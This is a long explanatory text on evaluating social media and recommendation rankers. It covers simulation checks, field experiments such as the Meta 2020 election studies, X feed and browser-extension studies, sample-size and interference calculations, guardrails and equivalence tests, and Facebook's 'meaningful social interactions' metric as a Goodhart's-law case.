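A simulation should first reproduce an experiment with a known result. Barlacchi and colleagues (2025) say that their findings confirm Lee and Hosanagar's experiment on a retailer's website, but the results match only in the direction of the effects, which many different models could reproduce. For a stricter test, an evaluator could fit the model to the customers who saw no recommendations, simulate the same two weeks with recommendations, and check whether the leading subcategory's share of purchases rises by as much as it did in the experiment. The Netflix researchers checked their demand model in a similar way.

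A simulation has to be tested on the behaviour that drives its result. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) criticises social media simulations that are validated only by checking whether the generated posts superficially resemble real ones. Realistic posts are weak evidence that simulated people respond to a new ranker as real people would.

The next check is to change the rule by which users choose and run the simulation again. Each version should include zero adoption, a random ranker and a ranker that is never retrained, because these controls separate the effects of users' habits, personalisation and the loop. An evaluator might get these invented results, which show the effect of raising adoption from 0 to 0.5:

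| How simulated users choose | Change in collective Gini | Change in different items per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed tastes | +0.04 | +0.6 |
| By repeating past choices | +0.09 | +0.2 |
| By following the crowd | +0.15 | −0.3 |

Lucherini and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for all simulation results. Repeated runs of one version show how much its results vary by chance, but not how much they depend on the choice rule. Even if chance moved each Gini figure here by only 0.01, the evaluator would still need to report an increase of 0.04 to 0.15. For the variety each person buys, the simulation doesn't establish even the direction of the effect, so the evaluator would need to measure it with real users.

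## Testing effects on real users

A simulation can show that a ranker could make people's opinions more hostile or their purchases more alike. To find out whether it does, someone has to change the feeds of some real users and compare those users with others whose feeds stayed the same. Companies run such tests constantly, but mostly to measure engagement. Researchers who want to measure effects on political attitudes, knowledge or mental health have to persuade a company to cooperate or find a way to work without its help.

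### What each design can identify

| Design | What the researcher does | What it can identify | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | Runs accounts that differ in one behaviour, such as which videos they finish | How the ranker responds to that behaviour | How many people behave that way, and what the feed does to them |
| Donated data | Collects feeds that volunteers agree to share | What real people saw | Whether seeing it changed them |
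| Browser extension | Reorders, removes or adds posts before they appear on screen | The effect of a new ranker on behaviour and attitudes | Phone apps, and most of the platform's own pool of posts |
| Feed-setting experiment | Pays randomly chosen users to switch to another feed the platform offers | The effect of the platform's ranker compared with that alternative | Rankers the platform doesn't offer |
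| Experiment run by the platform | Changes the ranker on the company's servers for randomly chosen users | The effect on every device, with complete records | Questions the company doesn't want to ask |

A test account has no opinions, so it can't show whether a recommender changes them. Donated feeds come from real users, whom researchers can also survey, as Milli and colleagues did in their Twitter audit. Such a survey measures how users react to particular tweets, but not how several weeks of similar tweets affect them.

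Browser extensions let researchers test rankers that no platform has built. The platform sends its posts to the user's browser as usual, the extension passes them to the researchers' server, and the server returns them in a new order. This takes a moment, so the researchers have to delay the control group's feed by the same amount. Otherwise the users with reordered feeds might use the site less because it had become slower.

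A feed-setting experiment is simpler, but participants know which feed they are on and some switch back. Platforms can avoid both problems and test on a scale outsiders can't match, as Netflix did with about a million users in each of eight groups.

### The 2020 election experiments on Facebook and Instagram

The largest political experiments on ranking come from a collaboration between Meta and outside academics during the 2020 US presidential election. Users agreed to take part, Meta changed their feeds, and the researchers surveyed them before and after the vote.

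Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced users' ranked feeds with newest-first ones. These users saw more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. After three months, there was no significant change in their affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested the echo-chamber theory more directly, with 23,377 Facebook users. From September 24 to December 23, Facebook showed users in the treatment group less content from friends, Pages and groups that shared their political leaning. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. None of the eight preregistered attitude measures changed detectably, and the results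 rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

The treatment was weaker than it sounds. Sources with no clear political leaning gained more of the freed space than opposing sources did, and people became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw. Political posts also made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw.

Other changes had no detectable effect on attitudes either:

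- Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds reduced the amount of political news people saw but left polarization unchanged, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.
- Cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources, which did not affect belief in false claims, changed none of the other outcomes that Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) report in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*.
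- Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political advertisements for random subsets of 36,906 Facebook users. The working paper on the same experiment, which also covers 25,925 Instagram users, reports no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization or turnout after six weeks.

Meta could not block publication, and the academics received no payment. Iyer recounts that Michael Wagner, a professor who assessed the collaboration from outside, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta's influence over the agenda had reduced the researchers' independence. The more important limitation is that the participants were existing users, and taking something away from people who have used it for years may not show how it affected them when it was new.

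### Moving hostile posts down on X

The Meta experiments varied the source or age of the posts users saw, while *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) varied how hostile the posts were. In July and August 2024, the team recruited Democrats and Republicans whose For You feeds on X were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. These made up about a third of political posts and 10.6% of the average feed.

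The extension left the feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for a week. In one experiment, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in a parallel one, it added more of them at random positions. Each experiment had its own control group, and 1,256 people completed the study. They rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Effect on warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
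|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts | 727 | +2.11 degrees | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| More hostile posts | 529 | −2.48 degrees | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both intervals come close to zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because opposite changes to the feed moved feelings in opposite directions by similar amounts. Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were unlikely to be giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

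In short surveys inside the feed, users who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale. The emotional effects had disappeared by the final survey. Time spent, reposts and likes did not differ significantly, but the groups were too small to rule out changes a company would care about.

Piccardi and colleagues tested a drastic change, a 91% cut in exposure to hostile posts, and chose participants who saw plenty of politics in their feeds. Someone whose feed is mostly football would presumably respond less. The treatment also lasted only a week, so the experiment can't show whether the warmer feelings would have lasted or grown.

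### Why switching a ranker on differs from switching it off

In 2023 X let users choose between its ranked feed and a newest-first feed of the accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, regardless of which they had been using before. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had started on the newest-first feed, so the team could run two experiments at once, one on switching the ranker on and one on switching it off.

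| Outcome | Ranker switched on | Ranker switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | +0.14 SD | −0.06 SD (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

The shift in views appeared in answers to several questions. Among people who started on the newest-first feed, 25.2% of those who moved to the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, rose from 33.4% to 40.9%. These comparisons include the roughly one in seven participants who did not keep to their assigned feed, so the effect on people who kept to theirs is probably a little larger.

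The effects of switching the ranker on and off clearly differ in size, although one being significant and the other not wouldn't prove this by itself. If switching the ranker off simply reversed the effect of switching it on, the last column would show a change of about −0.12. That is well outside the interval around the actual estimate, which runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.06.

Posts from news organisations were 58% less common in X's ranked feed than in its newest-first feed, while posts from political activists were 27% more common. The ranked feed also boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones. People who moved to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD, but people who left it did not unfollow such accounts. This probably explains much of the asymmetry between the effects of joining the ranked feed and leaving it.

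Suppose Ana has always used the newest-first feed and Omar has used the ranked feed for years. When Ana switches to the ranked feed, it shows her an activist she had never heard of, and she follows the account. Omar followed the same activist two years ago. When he switches to newest first, he keeps seeing the activist's posts, because that feed shows everyone he follows. Switching to the ranked feed can therefore have effects that switching away from it doesn't easily undo.

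The uploaded feeds fit this account. Gauthier and colleagues found that, at the end of the study, the share of posts from conservative accounts in participants' newest-first feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had never switched. Only 599 participants supplied feeds at that stage, and a minority of them had started on newest first, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

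Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the newest-first feed react differently to the same posts, since they were older, more educated and more interested in news. Reweighting the two groups to match on such characteristics barely changed the results, but it can't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a strong wish to control one's own feed. An experiment that randomly assigned new users to one feed or the other, then switched half of each group a year later, would show which explanation is correct.

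Evaluators should choose a test that fits the decision it will inform. If a regulator is considering a right to opt out, the test should measure what happens when people leave the ranked feed. A company introducing a ranker in a new country needs to know what happens when people first encounter it, and an opt-out test could wrongly reassure the company.

The asymmetry between switching a ranker on and switching it off might explain why policy views didn't change when Guess and colleagues removed the ranker in 2020. It doesn't explain the null result for affective polarization, because on X that outcome didn't change in either direction, at least over seven weeks. The change in policy views on X came mainly from Republicans and independents, and the result could be quite different on a platform whose ranker favoured liberal activists or no activists.

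### Five new rankers on three platforms

For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) invited researchers to propose rankers that might improve political life, and a panel of judges chose among the entries. The team tested three winning designs and two of its own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

Most of the designs draw on bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. One of them, Diverse Approval, had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Democrat and an average Republican would each find a post. The lower rating became the post's bridging score, and the minimum score was 3. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans would fall below the minimum, while a post rated 4 and 3 would meet it, even though both average 3.5.

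Two other rankers used classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to reward posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. One of the two rankers also penalized insults, threats and moral outrage. The table gives polarization in the units of the published index and time in minutes per day, and marks results significant at the 5% level with †.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Facebook | X | Reddit |
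|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic posts down | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
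| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable outlets across the political range | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The groups, including a control group of 2,729, total 9,709 people, which is everyone with usable data from the extension. Stray and colleagues report a sample size of 9,386, which counts only those who had also completed the first survey.

The researchers preregistered ten outcomes. With all five rankers pooled, polarization fell by 0.027, a measure of people's experiences on the platforms worsened by 0.038 SD, and time spent changed. Well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party and support for political violence did not change significantly. The estimate for well-being is near zero and fairly precise, with an interval from about −0.04 to 0.03. The interval for news knowledge is wider, from about −0.11 to 0.07, and is consistent with a modest loss or a small gain.

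If a ranker had no effect on any of ten independent outcomes, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A strict correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The decline in experiences meets that threshold, but the fall in polarization does not, with a p-value of about 0.02. All five rankers moved polarization in the same direction, which is reassuring, but they share a control group, so an unusual control group would affect all five comparisons.

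The effect on polarization is likely to be about 0.04 in ordinary SD units, which is still small but larger than the published 0.027. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 degrees (0.042 SD), and the equivalent gap in comfort with having friends from each party shrank by 0.034 SD. An index that combines the two should move by at least 0.038 of its own SD. The published figure is smaller than either part, probably because the team averaged standardized answers without rescaling the result.

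The 2 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found on X is an increase in warmth towards the other party. The 1.5 degrees is a narrowing of the gap in warmth towards the two parties, and about half of it seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

#### Time spent and experience

The main results for time spent were decreases of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and an increase of 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues describe these effects as small. But participants averaged only 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook and 3.0 on X on their computers, so time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and rose by about 11% on X. Companies consider gains of well under 1% a success, so a 7% loss would matter to Facebook.

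The headline figures probably reflect only the two Jigsaw-based rankers. They match the separate estimates for those two almost exactly, whereas a simple average across all five rankers shows an increase of only 0.13 minutes in time spent on X. This may be because the statistical model compares users only with others at the same stage of the study on the same date, and the other three rankers started about a month later. Diverse Approval, the ranker closest to the original idea of bridging, significantly reduced time on X.

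The experiment is good evidence that X's own ranker did not maximise time spent on desktop computers, since outsiders with no access to X's data were able to increase it. It is weaker evidence that a less polarizing feed has no drawbacks. Add News produced the largest fall in polarization but also the largest decline in reported experience (−0.068 SD). People may find news unpleasant, or may miss the posts it displaced.

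#### Who stayed, and on which device

More than 17,000 people installed the extension, but many removed it within days. 5,700 people answered the survey before the election, and 3,739 answered the last one in January. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison, but the survey results describe unusually patient people. The last survey came only three to four months after the rankers started, although the whole study took six months.

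The extension worked only on computers. Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, but someone at that minimum still saw the platform's ordinary ranker most of the time. A ranker that also covered phones might well have a larger effect. But scaling the estimate up in proportion would be wrong, because people may use their phones for different things, and participants who spent less time on the computer may have spent more on their phones instead.

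### When hiding toxic posts made people feel worse

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding toxic content worsened users' mental health. The study used a browser extension that hid posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit if a classifier predicted that at least a third of readers would call them toxic. It enrolled 1,394 people in 2024 and 2025, and the analysis covers 664 who used the extension and answered a second survey after six weeks.

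Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire rose by 12 percentage points. The difference persisted in a smaller follow-up after 12 weeks and was similar during and outside the 2024 election campaign.

For one control group, the extension hid a similar number of posts at random. Their mental health did not change, so gaps in conversations or a shorter feed can't be the whole explanation. Compared with this group alone, people from whom the extension hid toxic posts had symptoms 0.20 SD worse.

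Loneliness may be the link, since it rose by 0.34 SD. An angry comment from a cousin is unpleasant, but it also tells Ana what her cousin is worried about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from personal contacts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign how many friends' posts people saw, and they added the loneliness questions partway through the study.

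The result is hard to reconcile with the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where the ranker that moved toxic posts down changed well-being by 0.003 SD, with an interval of about ±0.05. The interventions differ, because users can still scroll to a post that has been moved down but can't see one that has been hidden. The questionnaires differ too. The Challenge asked how often people felt cheerful, calm or rested, while Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used clinical screening questions. Until someone tests both interventions with the same questions, a company that plans to hide toxic posts should measure the effect on mental health rather than assume it will be positive.

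### How many people a test needs

The number of people determines which effects a test can find. In the simplest comparison of two equal groups, the number needed in each group to detect a difference of $d$ standard deviations is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For an effect of 0.03 SD, $n$ is 15.7/0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group.

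| Effect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.15 SD | 700 |
| 0.12 SD | 1,100 |
| 0.04 SD | 9,800 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 |

Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many users. The required sample includes only people who answer the final survey. If only 40% of those who sign up answer it, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, each group has to start with about 43,600 people. The Challenge spent more than $400,000 to recruit its 9,386 users, so recruiting two groups of 43,600 at the same rate would cost at least $3.7 million.

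Surveying people before and after the experiment reduces the required sample, because political feeling varies more between people than within the same person over a few months. If the two answers have a correlation of $r$, comparing changes multiplies the required sample by $2(1-r)$. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls from 17,400 to about 7,000. With a correlation below 0.5, subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes. Stray and colleagues used repeated surveys and pooled five rankers against one control group, which let them detect such a small effect. They did not have enough people to tell which ranker worked best. The difference between the estimates of −0.042 with the toxicity penalty and −0.015 without it could easily be due to chance.

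The earlier Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues had a null result, but it could only rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more, which is about 4 degrees on the thermometer gap in the Challenge. A fall of 1.5 degrees could have gone undetected on Facebook in 2020, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

In small studies, by contrast, statistically significant results tend to overstate the true effect. The mental-health estimate for hiding toxic posts had a standard error of 0.05 SD, so it had to be about 0.10 SD or more to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, every significant estimate would be at least double the true size. This is a reason to expect a repeat of that experiment to find an effect smaller than 0.15 SD, even if the direction is right.

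### When users affect one another

All these calculations assume that one person's feed doesn't affect anyone else's outcome. This is rarely true on a social network, a problem statisticians call interference. Iyer notes that in the 2020 experiment with newest-first feeds, treated users still saw posts from friends whose feeds were ranked. If ranking had made those friends angrier, some of that anger would have reached the newest-first group too.

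Suppose a new ranker makes its users 1 degree warmer towards the other party. Their posts then become less hostile, which warms their friends by up to another 0.5 degrees if all of those friends have the ranker.

| Test | Users with the new ranker | Users without it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand volunteers among millions | +1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half of all users, chosen individually | +1.25 | +0.25 | 1.00 |
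| Half of all towns, with 80% of friendships inside a town | +1.45 | +0.05 | 1.40 |
| Launch for everyone | +1.50 | – | 1.50 |

Randomizing individuals misses a third of the effect, however many people take part, because the control group also benefits or treated users have hardly any treated friends. Cluster randomization assigns whole towns, schools or groups of connected users to the same ranker. Most friends then share a condition, so the test comes close to measuring the effect of a full launch.

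Interference can also make an effect look too large. Suppose a shop has 100 lamps in stock and always sells them all, 50 to each half of its customers. A new ranker promotes the lamp to one half, who now buy 60, leaving 40 for the others. An ordinary A/B test would show 50% higher sales, but a full launch would still sell 100 lamps. Randomizing by market, such as cities with separate stock, avoids this problem because the two groups don't compete for the same goods.

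The price is a much larger sample. People in the same town resemble one another, so each additional person adds less information. If a cluster has $m$ people and the correlation between their outcomes is $\rho$, the required sample becomes

$$n_{\text{cluster}} = n\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

With clusters of 100 users and a correlation of 0.01 between users in the same cluster, the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.03 SD doubles to about 34,700 users per group, or nearly 350 clusters. With cities of 10,000 users, it rises to about 1.8 million users per group, or roughly 176 cities, and only a platform could run a test that large. If the extra effect from friends is large, though, the total effect is larger and the test needs fewer people.

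A platform can measure the spillover by varying the share of people in each town who get the new ranker, for example none in some towns, half in others and nearly all in the rest. It can then compare people without the ranker across towns to see how much they gain or lose from their neighbours' feeds.

No experiment of this kind has tested the political effects described here. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* predicts that a platform would see larger effects than the extension did, because the ranker would reach phones, friends would influence one another, and creators would adapt to the new rewards. The first reason is very plausible, but the other two changes could make the effects larger or smaller. Creators, for example, might learn to imitate whatever a bridging classifier rewards without becoming more constructive.

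Some of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer such rankers to users of the social network Bluesky. People who choose a bridging feed will probably already be less hostile than those who don't, so any difference between the two groups would mostly reflect who signed up. Offering the feed first in randomly chosen communities would avoid this bias and also capture some of the effects friends have on one another.

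## Turning many measures into one decision

One ranker may hold people's attention best while another shows them less harmful content. To choose between them, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the measures. The rule belongs in the dated specification, along with the names of the people who chose the values behind it.

### Three ways to compare rankers

In this invented case, a higher score is better on every measure.

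| Ranker | Engagement | Safety | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In a Pareto comparison, the evaluator drops an option if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. B ties with C on engagement and competition and beats it on safety, so the evaluator drops C. A and B each beat the other on at least one measure, so both stay. This is a good first step because nobody has to decide which measure matters most, but it rarely leaves a single option.

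A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

| Weights for engagement, safety and competition | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.775 | 0.67 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A wins with the first set of weights and B with the second. If safety and competition have equal weights, A wins whenever engagement has more than about 54% of the total. A panel may find it easier to decide whether engagement should be above or below that threshold than to agree on an exact weight. Burke and colleagues describe a method that starts with comparisons instead of weights. Experts say which of two sets of scores is better, and a model learns the trade-offs from their answers.

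Weighted sums always produce a result, and they let a large gain on one measure make up for a small loss on another. They also let a large enough gain in engagement make up for serious harm. The weights mean little without the scales of the measures. For example, halving the safety and competition scores of both rankers gives A 0.475 and B 0.46 under the second set of weights, so A wins even though the weights are unchanged.

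A guardrail that requires a safety score of at least 0.5 removes A under either weighting. Guardrails suit harms that no amount of engagement should offset. Their weakness is that they reject a score of 0.49 but treat 0.50 and 0.90 the same.

Setting minimum scores can also lead to a compromise that a weighted sum would never choose. Suppose ranker D scores 0.84, 0.39 and 0.44, slightly below the midpoint between A and B on each measure. D remains after the Pareto comparison, but for any choice of weights, either A or B has a higher total. A panel that wanted at least 0.8 for engagement and 0.35 for safety would choose D.

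Burke and colleagues also ask whether an average is enough. B's safety score of 0.6 could be the average of 0.7 for adults, who make up 80% of users, and 0.2 for teenagers, in which case B would fail the guardrail for teenagers. If every candidate fails, the company has to build a better one, and the ranker already in use should be tested the same way.

### Carrying uncertainty into the decision

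The scores are estimates, so errors in them could change which ranker wins. Suppose each score in the invented case has a standard error of 0.08 and the errors are independent. The evaluator can repeatedly draw plausible values for all the scores and count how often each ranker wins. A wins about 90% of the draws with the first set of weights, and B wins about 91% with the second. Collecting more data would hardly help settle the choice, because the disagreement is about the weights.

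However, B does not meet the guardrail, which requires the lower 95% confidence limit of the safety score to be at least 0.5. B's score is 0.6, but its lower limit is 0.47. The evaluator could accept this risk if the harm is mild and easy to reverse. Otherwise the test needs about 1.7 times as many users, which would raise the lower limit to 0.5 if the score stayed at 0.6.

### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "safe"

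A small test can miss a large harm. In the specification for the news app, local reporters' total readership must not fall by more than 5%. These are three invented results:

| Test | Estimated change | 90% interval | Significant fall? | Rules out a 5% fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −3% | −7.9% to +1.9% | No | No |
| Larger | −1% | −2.6% to +0.6% | No | Yes |
| Very large | −2% | −2.8% to −1.2% | Yes | Yes |

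The first two tests both show no significant effect, but only the second is evidence that the ranker meets the guardrail. The third shows a real loss that is small enough to stay within the guardrail.

An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the effect is at least as large as some margin $\Delta$, and the data have to rule this out in both directions. With an estimate $d$ and a standard error $SE$, the ranker passes at the 5% level if

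$$\frac{d+\Delta}{SE} > 1.645 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{d-\Delta}{SE} < -1.645$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. In the small test, the first value is (−3 + 5)/3, or 0.67, so the ranker fails. In the larger test, the values are 4 and −6, so it passes. A guardrail usually needs only the first condition, since it is fine for reporters to gain readers. Statisticians call this one-sided version a non-inferiority test.

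Choosing the margin is a value judgement. The limit of 0.12 SD from the 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources is reassuring if the margin is 0.15, but not if it is 0.05. Small permitted losses also add up. Ten updates that each reduce reporters' readership by 5% would together reduce it by 40%.

Something similar may have happened to news on Facebook. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, examined reactions to 5.2 million posts from 40 US news organisations. They found a cumulative decline in reactions and suggest that some of the changes behind it were too small to detect at once. But reactions measure visibility only indirectly, and they may also have fallen because readers lost interest in news.

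### Spotify's rule for launching a change

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines such tests. Spotify recommends launching a change only if it meets four conditions:

- At least one success metric, such as minutes of music played, has significantly improved.
- Every guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, passes a non-inferiority test.
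- No metric has significantly worsened. This includes metrics, such as the share of users whose app crashes, that serve only as warnings.
- The experiment passes its quality checks, such as whether the groups are the size they should be.

They prefer this to a single combined score, which takes lengthy research to design and can leave staff unsure why a result came out as it did. But the third condition is strict. The news app's very large test would fail it despite meeting the 5% margin, so a company with enough users could reject changes over trivial losses.

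Adding guardrails also makes it harder for a good change to pass. If each of ten independent guardrails has an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all ten pass is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Schultzberg and colleagues correct this by giving each test more power. For ten guardrails, one group of success metrics and an overall target of 80%, each test needs 98.2% power, which requires about 2.3 times as many users. The guardrails need no stricter significance level, because a change must pass all of them, so adding one cannot make a bad change more likely to pass.

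### When to recommend cautiously or not at all

A similar rule can apply to each recommendation. In an August 2026 proposal, *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe consider apps that suggest places to go. A user cannot recover the time and money spent on a disappointing trip. They argue that when an app cannot confidently predict that a trip will be worthwhile, it should suggest something safer, such as a closer café, or nothing.

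Their first criterion allows a recommendation only if the trip is likely enough to be worth its cost:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{V-C}{\sigma}\right) \ge \alpha$$

Here $V$ is the expected benefit, $C$ is the expected travel cost, $\sigma$ is the app's uncertainty about the user and $\alpha$ is the required probability. $\Phi$ converts the fraction into a probability using the normal distribution. Suppose $V$ is 0.5, $C$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.6. After one trip, $\sigma$ is 1 and the probability is 58%, so the app does not recommend the place. After four trips, $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the probability is 66%, so the app recommends it.

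The second criterion limits expected regret, which is how much better off the user would be with the best alternative. Uğurel and Yabe tested both criteria on 250 simulated travellers in an imaginary city:

| Policy | Average net benefit per trip | Trips that cost more than they were worth |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% |
| Ordinary recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% |
| Probability of at least 0.6 | 0.231 | 24.8% |
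| Limited regret | 0.242 | 22.8% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% |

The ordinary recommender left 39.7% of travellers worse off than if they had chosen for themselves. With limited regret, the share was 31.3%, a reduction of 21%, although the paper describes it as roughly 30%. The paper also says the criteria close about two-thirds of the gap between the ordinary recommender and perfect knowledge, but the figures in the table give about half.

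Uğurel and Yabe prove that, under their assumptions, a single level of strictness is best. The simulation instead had two peaks, at probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, but their averages differ by less than the typical variation between runs, so the second peak may be due to chance. The regret criterion is also weaker in practice than in theory, because the simulated app compares a place only with others it might have recommended, not with places the user might have found alone.

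More data does not always justify more confidence. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) separates uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by changing preferences. In the travel simulation, $\sigma$ depends only on the number of past trips, so the app would assign high confidence to its predictions for a regular user even if their tastes had just changed.

The two criteria withheld 45% to 62% of recommendations, compared with 33% for the ordinary recommender. A company that counted accepted recommendations would probably see this as a failure, so an evaluator has to measure how trips turn out, including the ones people choose for themselves.

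### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. A ranker may select posts that score well for the wrong reasons, and producers may then learn to make more of them. Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed is a well-documented case.

In late 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less. The company responded with a new target called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which it designed in just over a month. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021) lists the points for each interaction, taken from internal documents. A like was worth 1 point and a comment of about five words or more 30. The company multiplied the total by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

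To help set these values, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The documents do not mention any survey questions about the content of posts or comments. Ana may treasure a long comment from her cousin, but a long comment from a stranger earned 9 points even if it was an insult.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the change worked by the company's main measures, slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day. But in surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse. BuzzFeed's chief executive told Facebook that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One Polish political party estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

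BuzzFeed had lost traffic and the party was explaining its own conduct, so neither is a neutral source. Facebook's own analysis gives their accounts some support. It found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments, and that the same was true of other popular publishers.

*Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) provides outside evidence, using posts from a sample of the public pages and groups that 1,115 Americans followed. The political share of these posts was 15.5% higher than expected from earlier trends in the first year after the change, and 22.1% higher over four years. The number of political posts barely changed.

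Zaman and colleagues conclude that Facebook had made non-political posts less visible, but their data cover what pages published, not what appeared in anyone's feed. A more direct reading is that pages published fewer non-political posts than expected, perhaps because such posts no longer reached many people. The four years also include the pandemic and the 2020 election.

Facebook found a partial remedy. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting civic and health posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares as they passed from user to user, after early tests showed that this reduced false content. Staff proposed extending the change to other topics. According to an internal memo, Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it meant a material loss of MSI, so the company was judging the remedy by the same faulty measure it was meant to correct.

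### Held-out measures, rotating audits and control groups

A held-out measure, which the company does not use to train the ranker or reward its staff, can reveal a divergence if it falls while the target rises. Facebook's 2018 surveys revealed such a divergence within months, but no rule required the company to act on the results. A held-out measure therefore needs a guardrail that the company agrees to in advance.

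The evaluator should also compare the measures within groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a way to find groups for whom a fast measure gives the wrong signal about a slower outcome. For example, clicks and satisfaction might both rise overall while teenagers click more but enjoy the app less.

Once staff know that a held-out measure can block a launch, they have a reason to aim for it too. Rotating audits make that harder. For the news app, an auditor could write 200 quiz questions, draw ten at random each quarter and publish most of them once the quiz is over. Repeating the unpublished ones would show whether one quarter's quiz was harder than the last. The city could also change auditors every few years, so that none comes to depend on the app's business.

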